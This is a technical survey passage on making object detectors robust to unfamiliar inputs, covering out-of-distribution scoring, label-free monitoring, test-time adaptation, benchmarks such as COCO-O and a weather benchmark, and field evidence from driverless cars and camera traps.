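Here fₖ is the detector's raw score for class k, and wₖ is a learned weight for that class. A low energy means the object looks familiar. Suppose there are three classes, all with a weight of 1. An object with raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 has an energy of −6.0, and one with raw scores of 1, −4 and −5 has an energy of −1.0. Softmax gives both objects a confidence of 0.99, because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. The energy also reflects how high the scores are overall.

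A small network φ then turns the energy into a probability that the object belongs to a known class:

p(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

The loss is −log p(known) for real objects and −log(1 − p(known)) for virtual outliers, so training raises p(known) for real objects and lowers it for virtual outliers.

The usual measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. Developers set the threshold so that 95% of detections on known objects pass. FPR95 is the percentage of detections on unknown objects that also pass, so lower is better. Du and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on one dataset and took the unknown objects from another.

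| Training data | Source of unknown objects | FPR95, energy score alone | FPR95, with virtual outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | COCO | 60.1 | 44.3 |
| BDD100K | Open Images | 55.0 | 35.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 56.9 | 47.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | Open Images | 58.7 | 51.3 |

The method hardly changed mAP on the known classes. A variant that gave the virtual outliers their own class, as in open-set detection, worked less well, with an FPR95 of 53.0 on BDD100K and COCO. Even the better version let through between a third and a half of the detections on unknown objects.

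### Problems with the standard test

FPR95 covers only objects that the detector has boxed, so it leaves out images where the detector returns no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K returned no box on 59% of the test images from Open Images. With virtual outliers, the figure was still 54%. Open Images is a general photograph collection, so the share on real roads could be quite different.

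If a detector puts boxes on 20 of 100 unknown objects and the check lets 44% of those boxes pass, the system flags about 11 objects as unknown, mislabels about 9 and misses the other 80. Its FPR95 would still be 44% if the detector had put boxes on all 100 objects and the check had let the same share pass.

Montoya and colleagues counted how many labelled unknown objects several detectors found and flagged as unknown. On average, the detectors flagged about 14% of the objects that resemble a known class, such as zebras for a detector trained on horses, and 3% to 9% of the objects least like the training data, depending on the type of check. These shares depend on the confidence threshold and exclude unlabelled unknown objects.

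The "unknown" images also contained known classes. Among them were 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, both of which are PASCAL classes. A detector that correctly found a person in one of these images received a penalty for it. After removing such images and adding others, Montoya and colleagues compared the PASCAL detectors again:

| Unknown objects | FPR95, energy score alone | FPR95, with virtual outliers |
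|---|---|---|
| COCO, similar to known classes | 45.5 | 44.6 |
| COCO, dissimilar | 56.2 | 44.9 |
| Open Images, similar | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| Open Images, dissimilar | 52.6 | 49.1 |

Virtual outliers still helped with dissimilar objects but gave no clear benefit for similar ones, which detectors most often mistake for a known class.

Another weakness is that the known and unknown objects come from different datasets, so a check can tell them apart by the style of the photographs instead of by the objects themselves. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) cites an analysis in which the advantage of virtual outliers largely disappeared when both kinds of object came from COCO. Pretraining may also inflate the results, because pretrained models may already have seen images similar to the supposedly unknown ones. *ICONIC-444* (2026),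 a dataset for testing image classifiers, addresses this problem.

Lee and colleagues also point out that scores vary with the size of the box, and with whether the edge of the image cuts it off. A single threshold may then reject many small known objects and almost no large unknown ones. Their method, PLUM, needs no retraining. It takes features from the last stage of the backbone, measures how far they lie from the known classes, and compares the result only with known objects of similar size and position:

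u = (1 + number of reference objects that fit no better) / (number of reference objects + 1)

If 9 of 999 reference objects fit the known classes no better than the new object does, u = (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a u of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

On BDD100K and COCO, PLUM had an AUROC of 95.1, compared with 86.9 for virtual outliers in Du and colleagues' experiments. AUROC is the probability, in per cent, that a random known object scores better than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 50. However, Lee and colleagues criticise this pairing of datasets.

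If the system warns whenever u is 0.05 or less, the method guarantees that at most 5% of known objects in each group trigger a warning. This guarantee requires the reference and field objects to come from the same distribution. If the detector has only processed cars in daylight, a car at night may resemble an unknown object, so false warnings can become more common in the conditions where a reliable check is needed.

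### Monitoring a detector without labels

A check on single objects doesn't tell developers whether a new version of their detector works better in the field than the old one. Measuring that directly requires labelled field images. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the stability of the detector's boxes as a substitute. If slightly more noise or less brightness makes a box jump or disappear, the detection was probably unreliable.

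1. Make nine copies of the image with small changes in brightness, contrast, colour, blur, noise or sharpness. None of these moves an object.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. For each ordered pair of copies, find the best overlap (IoU) in the second copy for each box in the first. Count overlaps below 0.5 as zero.
4. Add up these overlaps and divide by the number of boxes in the first copy.
5. Average over all 72 ordered pairs.

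If the first copy has two boxes, and their best overlaps in the second copy are 0.9 and 0.4, the 0.4 counts as 0 and the pair scores (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. In their experiments, Manoharan and colleagues divided instead by the number of boxes detected on the unaltered image at a lower confidence threshold, which also lowers the score when the detector finds objects only with low confidence.

They compared a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet, both trained to find cars and lorries, on 1,000 images from the driving dataset KITTI. For each image, they checked whether the consensus score favoured the same detector as the F1 score, which they calculated from human labels. The two agreed on 166 of 178 images, or 93%. With other detectors and label-based measures, agreement ranged from 88% to 98%.

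Manoharan and colleagues excluded the other 822 images because the detectors differed by no more than 0.15 on at least one of the two scores. A developer in the field could not repeat this selection, because computing F1 scores requires labels. They also used labels to choose the 0.15 threshold, by looking at which disagreements remained. The 93% therefore applies to images on which the detectors clearly differed, and it concerns which detector is better, not how accurate either one is.

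A detector can score well while making the same mistake in every copy. If it takes a statue for a pedestrian and draws the same box in all nine copies, every overlap is 1. The formula ignores class labels, so a lorry that the detector always labels as a car also counts as a perfect result. A car missed in every copy lowers the score only if the detector finds it at the lower confidence threshold. The method gives a score of 0 to any copy without detections, so an empty road scores 0 even when the detector is right to return no boxes.

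Some training methods could further weaken the link between stability and accuracy. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe one that trains a detector to return the same boxes and classes for an image and an altered copy of it. This may well make the detector more accurate, but it would probably raise the consensus score even where the boxes are wrong.

Nine passes through the detector took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. That is too slow to run on every frame of a video, but fast enough for a sample of recorded images.

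### Adapting to the field during use

Test-time adaptation goes beyond flagging an unfamiliar input and tries to help the detector handle it. It can adjust either the model or the image, and it needs no labels.

The simplest way to change the model is to update its normalisation. Many networks subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 by day, but 1 and 0.25 at night. A value of 1.25 is high for the night, but normalising it with the daytime figures gives (1.25 − 2) / 0.5 = −1.5. The night figures give (1.25 − 1) / 0.25 = +1, which is in the range the later layers learned from.

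Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, also adjusts the scale and offset that follow each normalisation to make the model's predictions more confident. This requires an additional training step during use. It is risky because the model can become more confident in a wrong prediction, and each wrong adjustment affects how it processes the next images. Video increases the risk because consecutive frames are so similar. A car's detector that adapts to a long tunnel still has settings for the tunnel when the car comes out. Earlier tests also become less useful, because the adapted model is no longer the one engineers tested.

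Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Back to the Source* (2022), leaves the model alone and changes the image. It uses a diffusion model that has learned to generate images like those in the training set:

1. Add random noise to the field image, which drowns out much of the original damage.
2. Remove the noise in steps with the diffusion model, which pulls the image towards the training distribution.
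3. At each step, compare blurred versions of the result and the original, and correct the result so that the broad layout stays the same.
4. Run the recognition model on both the original and the redrawn image, and combine the predictions.

The method processes each image separately, so errors don't build up from one image to the next. In Gao and colleagues' tests on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs, it held up where adapting the model did badly, such as on small batches or a mixture of different kinds of damage. Those tests used classifiers, and the risk is greater for detectors because a distant pedestrian almost vanishes in the blurred version of the image, so the method may fail to preserve it. The diffusion model could also redraw an unknown object as something more familiar, hiding the object that should have triggered a warning.

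Redrawing an image is also slow. If it takes 50 steps of 20 milliseconds each, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres before the detector starts. The delay hardly matters for wildlife photographs that ecologists analyse overnight.

### Responding to a warning

The mildest response is to abstain by withholding the label. A wheat-counting program can leave an image out and leave the counting to a person. A car should keep the box even when it withholds the label, since an unidentified object can still block the road. It can treat the object as an obstacle of unknown type and leave more room around it.

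A second sensor can catch objects that the camera-based detector misses. While driving, a car can compare lidar data with the detector's output, as Li and colleagues did to collect CODA. The comparison has to run separately from the detector, because a model that combines both sensors can still miss obstacles that the lidar registers, as happened in *Fail2Drive*. Sensors can also fail at the same time, for instance in dense fog.

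Slowing down gives a car more time to respond to an unfamiliar object. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 60 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 20 metres from half that speed. The slower car also records more images of the object as it approaches, some of them from closer up.

Handing over to a person works only if the car can stay safe until that person understands the situation. If that takes five seconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres. In most emergencies, the car has to slow down or stop by itself first.

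Operating limits prevent some of these situations. The developer specifies the conditions in which the system may run, such as certain streets, daylight and good visibility. If those conditions aren't met, the system does not start, or stops safely if it is already running. A clock, a map and a visibility sensor can enforce these limits even when the detector is wrong with high confidence. But the limits cover only conditions the developer anticipated, and an unfamiliar object such as an elephant can still appear on a permitted street in good weather.

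### Missed warnings and needless stops

Suppose a fleet of cars detects a million known objects and 100 unknown ones, and a car stops whenever the check raises a warning. At the usual threshold, 5% of the known objects cause a needless stop. The check misses 44 of the unknown objects, based on Du and colleagues' FPR95 of 44% for BDD100K and COCO. The other rows use invented figures for less sensitive thresholds. The last two columns give the total harm, measured in needless stops, under two assumptions about how bad a miss is.

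| Known objects that pass | Needless stops | Unknown objects missed | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 stops | Cost if a miss equals 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,000 | 44 | 94,000 | 490,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 70 | 80,000 | 710,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90 | 91,000 | 901,000 |
| No check | 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the 99% threshold is best. If a miss is as bad as 10,000, the fleet should accept 50,000 needless stops, even though only about one warning in 900 is real.

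If slowing down costs a twentieth as much as stopping and prevents harm just as well, the 95% threshold becomes cheaper than the 99% threshold under the first assumption, at 2,500 + 44,000 = 46,500 compared with 70,500. But if unfamiliar conditions such as night driving double the share of known objects that trigger a warning from 5% to 10%, and the cars stop for each one, the total cost rises to 144,000 and the fleet would be better off without the check.

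None of these thresholds affects unknown objects that the detector draws no box around. If there are 400 of them, they add 400,000 to every row under the first assumption, more than four times everything else combined at the 99% threshold. To reduce that amount, the fleet needs lidar, lower speeds or tighter operating limits.

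## Which gains carry over to natural shifts

A technique that works well on artificial corruptions may help much less with natural shifts, such as nightfall or a new city. Stylised training, for example, closed 42% of the gap in the densest simulated fog but only 12% on real night images. Larger studies cover many more models and techniques, and some compare augmentation with better backbones and more pretraining data.

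### Taori and colleagues' test of image classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. The classifiers included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used special augmentation or another measure meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The artificial tests used computed corruptions, repainted images and adversarial examples, which are images altered to raise the model's loss. The seven natural tests used unmodified images. One of them, ImageNetV2, is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set.

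A classifier can do well on shifted images simply because it is good in general. Suppose that classifier A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift, while B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but A loses much less when the images change. To separate the two qualities, Taori and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for the 78 ordinary classifiers and fitted a line. (They first put both accuracies on a logit scale, log[p / (1 − p)], on which the points lie closer to a straight line.) The line predicts how well a classifier should do under shift, given its ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

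effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts

If the line predicts 68% for A and 79% for B, A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −3.

High effective robustness is not enough by itself, because a technique can lift a classifier above the line while making it less accurate on both tests. Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, which is the accuracy under shift with the technique minus the accuracy without it. Training on adversarial examples shows why both measures are needed. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across similar video frames, adversarially trained models were steadier than ordinary models but less accurate. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, while their relative robustness, calculated for the ResNet-50 models, averaged −8.5 points.

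On ImageNetV2, the line fitted the ordinary classifiers almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). Most of the robust classifiers also lay close to it, so their gains on artificial corruptions carried over little or not at all to new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line.

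### COCO-O

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to detectors. They searched the internet for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and labelled 6,782 images with COCO's 80 classes. The images belong to six domains: weather, paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches, and handmade objects such as toys and origami. Only the weather images, 961 photographs of rain, snow and fog, resemble what a car or a wildlife camera would record. The COCO-O score is the mean over the six domains, so five-sixths of it depends on images that most detectors will never process in the field.

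Mao and colleagues fitted their line to 11 older detectors and found a slope of 0.45:

effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

A detector on the line scores 45% as high on COCO-O as on COCO. If its COCO score rises by 10 points, its COCO-O score rises by 4.5 and the gap widens by 5.5.

They then tested more than 100 detectors. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell 21 points, from 37.4 on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O. It scored 25.1 on the weather images and 9.8 on sketches. The table shows what happened when they changed one thing about this detector.

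| Change to Faster R-CNN | COCO | COCO-O | Weather images only | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 | −0.4 |
| Stylised training | 36.1 | 20.4 | – | +4.1 |
| Backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 38.9 | 18.7 | 30.1 | +1.2 |
| Whole detector pretrained on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | 30.1 | +0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 backbone | 41.2 | 20.0 | 31.6 | +1.4 |
| Swin-T backbone | 42.5 | 21.1 | 34.2 | +1.9 |
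| PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 | +4.3 |

Stylised training, the method of Michaelis and colleagues, closed 19% of the gap but lowered the COCO score by 1.3 points. The transformer backbone PVTv2-B2 gained 8.5 points on COCO-O and closed 40% of the gap. But it also raised the COCO score by 8.2 points, for which the line predicts a gain of 3.7 points on COCO-O. Measured against the line, the two changes improved robustness by similar amounts, 4.5 points for stylised training and 4.7 for the backbone. The backbone is still the better choice for a developer who cares only about the final score, because it scores higher on both tests.

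Stylised training also did better on COCO-O than its results on artificial corruptions suggested. It had closed 12% of the gap on COCO-C, where it gained less than half as much as a large ResNeXt backbone, but on COCO-O it gained slightly more than ResNeXt-101. This is probably because its training images imitate paintings, and COCO-O contains paintings and other art. Mao and colleagues give no separate weather score for stylised training, so its gain on COCO-O is little evidence of how well it handles rain or snow.

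Mixup also helped on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues retrained the YOLOX-S detector with one of its usual augmentations removed at a time. Removing mixup lowered the COCO-O score the most, from 19.8 to 17.7. Removing colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness and colour, lowered it by only 0.3 points. Because the other augmentations stayed in place, colour jitter might help more in a detector that has no other augmentation.

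Adversarial training did badly again. RobustDet, which trains a detector to resist adversarial attacks, lowered an SSD detector's COCO score from 42.0 to 31.0 and its COCO-O score from 18.7 to 13.7. Det-AdvProp, which normalises clean and adversarial images separately during training, avoided these losses and raised the COCO-O score of EfficientDet-D1 from 22.0 to 22.9, closing 5% of that detector's gap.

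Changes to other parts of the detector had little effect. Of the new detection heads, which predict classes and boxes, the best gave Faster R-CNN an effective robustness of +0.6. Longer training did not consistently help. DETR, which replaces the usual detection procedure with a transformer, scored 42.0 on COCO but only 17.1 on COCO-O, 1.8 points below the score expected from its COCO result.

The pretraining method mattered as well as the amount of data. SwAV, which pretrains a backbone without labels, gave a higher COCO score than ordinary pretraining on the same ImageNet photographs (38.6 vs. 37.4) but a lower COCO-O score (15.5 vs. 16.4).

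Finally, Mao and colleagues compared 53 of the strongest detectors then available. EVA, a model with about a billion parameters and very broad pretraining, came first. The most robust detector trained only on COCO and the standard ImageNet, ViTDet-H, had an effective robustness of 7.9 and did not make the top ten. Mao and colleagues caution that the large models' pretraining data may have included images like those in COCO-O. A model pretrained on thousands of cartoon dogs doesn't have to generalise from photographs to detect another one. This may not matter to a developer, since the detector works either way, but it means a high COCO-O score doesn't show how the model would handle images unlike any in its training data.

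### From clear days to night, rain and fog

Wu and Deng's 2022 benchmark is closer to field use. Detectors are trained on road images from clear days, then tested on four other conditions without further training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used it in *RT-SDGOD* (2026) to compare recent detectors fast enough for live video. They trained the detectors on 19,395 clear-day images and tested them on 8,313 from clear days, 26,158 from clear nights, 3,775 in fog, 3,501 in rain at dusk and 2,494 in rain at night. The table gives AP50 over seven classes of road user, and its last column averages the four unfamiliar conditions.

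| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Fog | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-L | 62.7 | 48.1 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 22.4 | 38.4 |
| D-FINE-L | 63.1 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| DEIMv2-L | 63.9 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| RF-DETR-L | 68.6 | 56.4 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 33.5 | 47.7 |
| RF-DETR-L with OA-DG | 68.3 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
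| RF-DETR-L with PhysAug | 68.4 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 55.2 | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| RT-SDGDet | 68.9 | 58.0 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 |

D-FINE-L and DEIMv2-L are within a point of each other on clear days but six points apart in the other conditions. Co-DETR, the detector that *VFM⁴SDG* combined with six augmentations, had nearly the same clear-day score as RF-DETR-L, 68.1, but averaged 38.2 in the other four conditions.

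Zhang and colleagues added the same six augmentations to RF-DETR-L, one at a time. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 points, or 4% to 8% of the model's 20.9-point gap. OA-DG, which mixes images while accounting for where the objects are, helped least on average. PhysAug, which alters an image's frequencies to imitate changes in lighting and camera, tied with two others for the best average. Replacing YOLOv12-L with RF-DETR-L gained 9.3 points and closed 38% of YOLOv12-L's gap, though RF-DETR-L needs about 40% more computation per image.

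Some of the larger gains depend on a single class. PhysAug raised DEIMv2-L's score in rain at dusk from 51.0 to 54.6, and motorcycles account for 2.6 of those 3.6 points. Their AP50 rose from 47.5 to 65.6, while no other class improved by more than 2.3 points. In fog, four of the six augmentations made DEIMv2-L worse.

Most of the additional errors were missed objects. RF-DETR-L missed 8.6% of objects on clear days, 11.9% on clear nights, 26.7% in rain at night and 28.6% in fog. When Zhang and colleagues progressively degraded daytime images, detectors of this type missed more and more objects but hardly confused classes more often. Detectors in the *ContextShift* experiments similarly missed objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

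The detectors may have relied on too few features of each object. Covering the small area that a detector had relied on most made its confidence drop sharply, whereas covering a random area of similar size made almost no difference. If rain or glare hides that area, the detector can miss the object.

Their own method, RT-SDGDet, trains the detector to use more of the object. RF-DETR searches an image with a set of queries, each of which can return one box. The method adds three things to its training:

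1. It assigns up to six queries to each object.
2. It penalises queries on the same object for drawing on the same parts of the image.
3. It makes an altered copy of the image, and trains queries that rely on the same parts in both versions to produce similar features.

RT-SDGDet closed 15% of the gap without slowing the finished detector. Its first two steps alone, which need no altered images, gave a mean of 50.0, higher than any of the six augmentations did. The method's inventors made this comparison. The full version still scored 18 points lower in unfamiliar conditions than on clear days.

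### Artificial corruptions as a substitute for real weather

*GIFT* collects results for the augmentation OA-DG under both artificial and real changes. On the artificial corruptions of Cityscapes-C, OA-DG raised a Faster R-CNN's mean score from 15.4 to 21.8, closing 24% of the gap to its clean score of 42.2. On the real weather benchmark, it raised a Faster R-CNN's mean score from 27.9 to 31.8, closing 14% of the gap, and it closed 4% with RF-DETR-L.

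The difference is clearer in fog, where OA-DG's gain carries over to the weather benchmark but closes much less of the gap than in the simulated test. OA-DG raised the score from 29.8 to 38.4 in the simulated fog of Cityscapes-C, closing 69% of the gap, and from 33.5 to 38.3 in the weather benchmark's fog, closing 21%. The likely reason, as with stylised training, is that the benchmark's foggy images also come from other places and cameras.

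*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) rates artificial tests more favorably, as a reliable proxy for real conditions. The evidence comes from segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For models trained on Cityscapes, the average score on artificial corruptions correlated strongly with the score on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was weaker for simulated fog alone. DetecBench, the part of the study that covers detectors, used only artificial changes.

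This evidence doesn't settle whether the gain from a particular technique will carry over. Good models tend to do well on every test, as Taori and colleagues' line shows, and that is enough to produce a strong correlation. Artificial corruptions can therefore help a developer choose between two very different networks, but they are less useful for judging an augmentation. Mintun and colleagues found that an augmentation helps classifiers most on corruptions that resemble it.

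DetecBench compared 61 detectors on artificial corruptions and adversarial attacks. It scored each detector by its worst result on any corruption at medium severity. All the scores were very low, partly because the detectors failed almost completely on some kinds of simulated motion blur and fog. Detectors with transformer backbones were more robust than most of those with convolutional ones, although ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, did about as well. The number of parameters mattered only moderately. DINO and DDQ-DETR, two successors of DETR, were relatively robust with a large Swin backbone and very poor with ResNet-50. So the same detection method can look robust or fragile depending on its backbone, which agrees with Mao and colleagues' results on natural shifts.

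### Broadly pretrained backbones

The largest gains on the weather benchmark come from DINOv2-Large, a backbone that Meta pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. An ordinary Faster R-CNN averaged 27.9 in the four unfamiliar conditions. According to *GIFT*, one with DINOv2-Large as its backbone averaged 52.1, even though the backbone stayed frozen and only the rest of the detector was trained on the road images. This closes 86% of the original 28.3-point gap. Among the older methods that *GIFT* lists, which include several augmentations, the best reached 33.5.

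The type of pretraining matters as well as the amount. With a different detector and all backbones frozen, SAM-Huge scored 69.7 on clear days, close to the 71.2 of the smaller DINOv2-Large. In rain at night, SAM-Huge scored 28.8, while DINOv2-Large scored 42.6. SAM was trained to outline objects, which may explain why its features work well for finding objects in clear images but are less stable when the images change.

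*GIFT* itself is a way to fine-tune such a backbone without losing what makes it robust. It changes the weights mainly through reflections of the form

H = I − 2vvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and v is a learned vector of length 1. With v = (1, 0), the reflection turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), which still has length 5. Reflecting a group of vectors in the same way also preserves the angles between them. The method combines six reflections in each layer that it adjusts, then learns how much of the change to apply and how strongly to weight each feature. Compared with the frozen backbone, this raised the mean in unfamiliar conditions from 54.1 to 59.4, the highest score reported on the benchmark in *GIFT*. But the clear-day score rose too, from 71.2 to 76.0, so the difference between the two shrank only from 17.1 to 16.6 points. Fine-tuning made the detector better everywhere without making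 it much less sensitive to the weather.

*GIFT* also claims a large lead on Cityscapes-C, with a mean of 43.5 compared with 21.8 for OA-DG, but the comparison is doubtful. *GIFT* describes its scores as AP50, yet its score for stylised training is identical to the one Michaelis and colleagues reported in COCO-style AP, which is stricter. The older methods in the list may therefore have been scored with the stricter metric.

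*DINOv3* (2025) presents the successor to DINOv2. A detector with about 100 million trainable parameters on top of the frozen backbone set a new record on COCO and led other top systems by a wider margin on COCO-O. In *VFM⁴SDG*, using DINOv3 to guide Co-DETR raised its score in rain at night by 10.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the best of the six augmentations. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of open-vocabulary detectors under artificial noise, likewise attributes much of the GLEE detector's robustness to the large pretrained backbone EVA-02.

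Mao and colleagues' caution applies to all of these models. A large collection of images from the internet will contain streets at night and in the rain, so these conditions may not be new to the backbone. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that even large foundation models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields. For example, models trained on ordinary colour photographs and their captions may suit thermal cameras poorly, so a backbone that helps in rain may not help a thermal detector.

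Large backbones are also slow. The *GIFT* detector processes only about five images a second on a desktop graphics card, and a car's onboard computer may be slower.

Research on pedestrian detection also suggests that varied training data helps. In 2021, Hasan and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. Specialised detectors that did very well on the dataset they were trained on did poorly on the others, while a general-purpose detector carried over better. Hasan and colleagues blamed designs tuned to popular benchmarks, as well as training images with too few pedestrians and too little variety. Pretraining on crowded, varied photographs from the web improved the results.

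### The shares side by side

The table collects the shares of the gap closed on artificial and natural shifts. "Weather benchmark" means the average over its four unfamiliar conditions.

| Technique | Detector | Test | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised training | Faster R-CNN | COCO-C (artificial) | 12% |
| Stylised training | Faster R-CNN | Real night images | 12% |
| Stylised training | Faster R-CNN | COCO-O | 19% |
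| ImageNet-21k pretraining | Faster R-CNN | COCO-O | 11% |
| PVTv2-B2 backbone | Faster R-CNN | COCO-O | 40% |
| OA-DG | Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes-C (artificial) | 24% |
| OA-DG | Faster R-CNN | Weather benchmark | 14% |
| Frozen DINOv2-Large backbone | Faster R-CNN | Weather benchmark | 86% |
| Six augmentations, one at a time | RF-DETR-L | Weather benchmark | 4% to 8% |
| RT-SDGDet | RF-DETR-L | Weather benchmark | 15% |
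| Switch to RF-DETR-L | YOLOv12-L | Weather benchmark | 38% |
| Generated night images | Small YOLO | Real night images | 45% |

Only rows with the same detector and the same test are directly comparable. On COCO-O, for example, PVTv2-B2 closed about twice as much of the gap as stylised training. On the weather benchmark, the DINOv2-Large backbone closed about six times as much as OA-DG. The 19% for stylised training and the 15% for RT-SDGDet don't show which method works better, because the first figure mostly measures the effect of art and the second measures the effect of weather.

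Xu's 45% for generated night images is calculated with the score of a detector trained partly on real night images as the upper limit. The other rows use the score on familiar images as the limit, so they probably understate how much of the recoverable gap each technique closed. Xu's generator also learned from real night photographs, while the augmentations on the weather benchmark used none.

The shares of the gap closed by backbones and new detectors include general improvement, as they did for NVIDIA's generated clips. With a PVTv2-B2 backbone, Faster R-CNN still lost 20.7 points between COCO and COCO-O, almost as many as before. On the weather images alone, the usual calculation would give a share above 100%, even though the detector still scored about eight points lower on them than on COCO.

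## What deployed systems show

The shares in the table above come from benchmarks, so they depend on which images researchers collected. Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer, and some of it shows very little about any particular technique.

The best evidence comes from tests at sites held out from training. Researchers train one model with a technique and another without it, then test both on photographs from cameras, cities or countries absent from the training data. Because both models process the same images, any difference between their scores comes from the technique or from chance in training.

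Before-and-after trials provide weaker evidence. A company updates its software and compares the number of failures in the weeks before and after, but the weather, the routes and the size of the fleet may have changed too, and one update often contains several fixes. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad month. If a fleet averages four failures a month and engineers release a fix after a month with nine, the next month will probably have about four even if the fix does nothing.

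Incident records, such as recall filings and crash reports, provide the weakest evidence about a technique because they seldom include how often the system handled the same situation correctly, and almost never how developers trained the detector. They are still worth reading because they cover whole systems in situations that nobody thought to put in a test set.

### Failure rates after a clean record

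Field trials of rare conditions are usually small, and many end without a single failure. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a trial. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n independent trials without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

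If a driverless car has stopped at all 60 flooded lanes it has come to, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 floods without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% failure rate is high for a large fleet. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If one trip in 10,000 came to a flooded lane, the fleet would encounter about 50 a week, and at a 1% failure rate a car would drive into the water about once every two weeks.

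The trials also have to be independent. Fifty cars that stop at the same flooded underpass during one storm are closer to one trial than to 50. A major software update restarts the count, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Ecologists fix camera traps to trees or posts to photograph passing animals. Each camera has the same background for months, so a model can learn to associate certain animals with a particular bush, which is useless at the next site. This makes camera traps a good natural experiment, and researchers have measured the drop in performance at new sites more thoroughly for them than for most other applications. Most of the scores are for classification, not detection.

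*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) was the first controlled study of this kind. The researchers trained models on images from some of the 20 cameras they used in the American Southwest, then tested them on other images from those cameras and on images from cameras left out of training. The classifiers' error rate more than doubled at the new sites. The detectors' performance fell much less, probably because an animal stands out from a bush almost anywhere, whereas telling a coyote from a dog depends on details that darkness or an awkward angle can hide.

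The camera-trap part of *WILDS*, the collection by Koh and colleagues, is much larger, with 182 classes and 48 test cameras left out of training. It also measures classification. An ordinary classifier had a macro F1 of 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over classes, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The classifier therefore got worse mainly on species with few photographs, which are often the ones ecologists care about most.

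*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) adapted copy-paste to this problem. Habitat is still a useful clue at a new site, so the method pastes each animal only onto empty photographs from cameras that have recorded the same species.

To check that this rule preserves habitat, the researchers also pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country. The table gives macro F1 for both versions and for Koh and colleagues' ordinary training.

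| Training | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Pasted onto backgrounds from cameras with the same species | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| Pasted onto backgrounds from the same country | 49.3 | 36.7 |

The two versions did equally well, within the variation between runs. Compared with ordinary training, matching by species gained 5.5 points at new cameras, equal to about a third of the original 16-point gap between familiar and new cameras. The figure is approximate because another team trained the baseline with its own settings. Pasting also helped at familiar cameras, so the gap narrowed only from 16.0 to 13.7 points.

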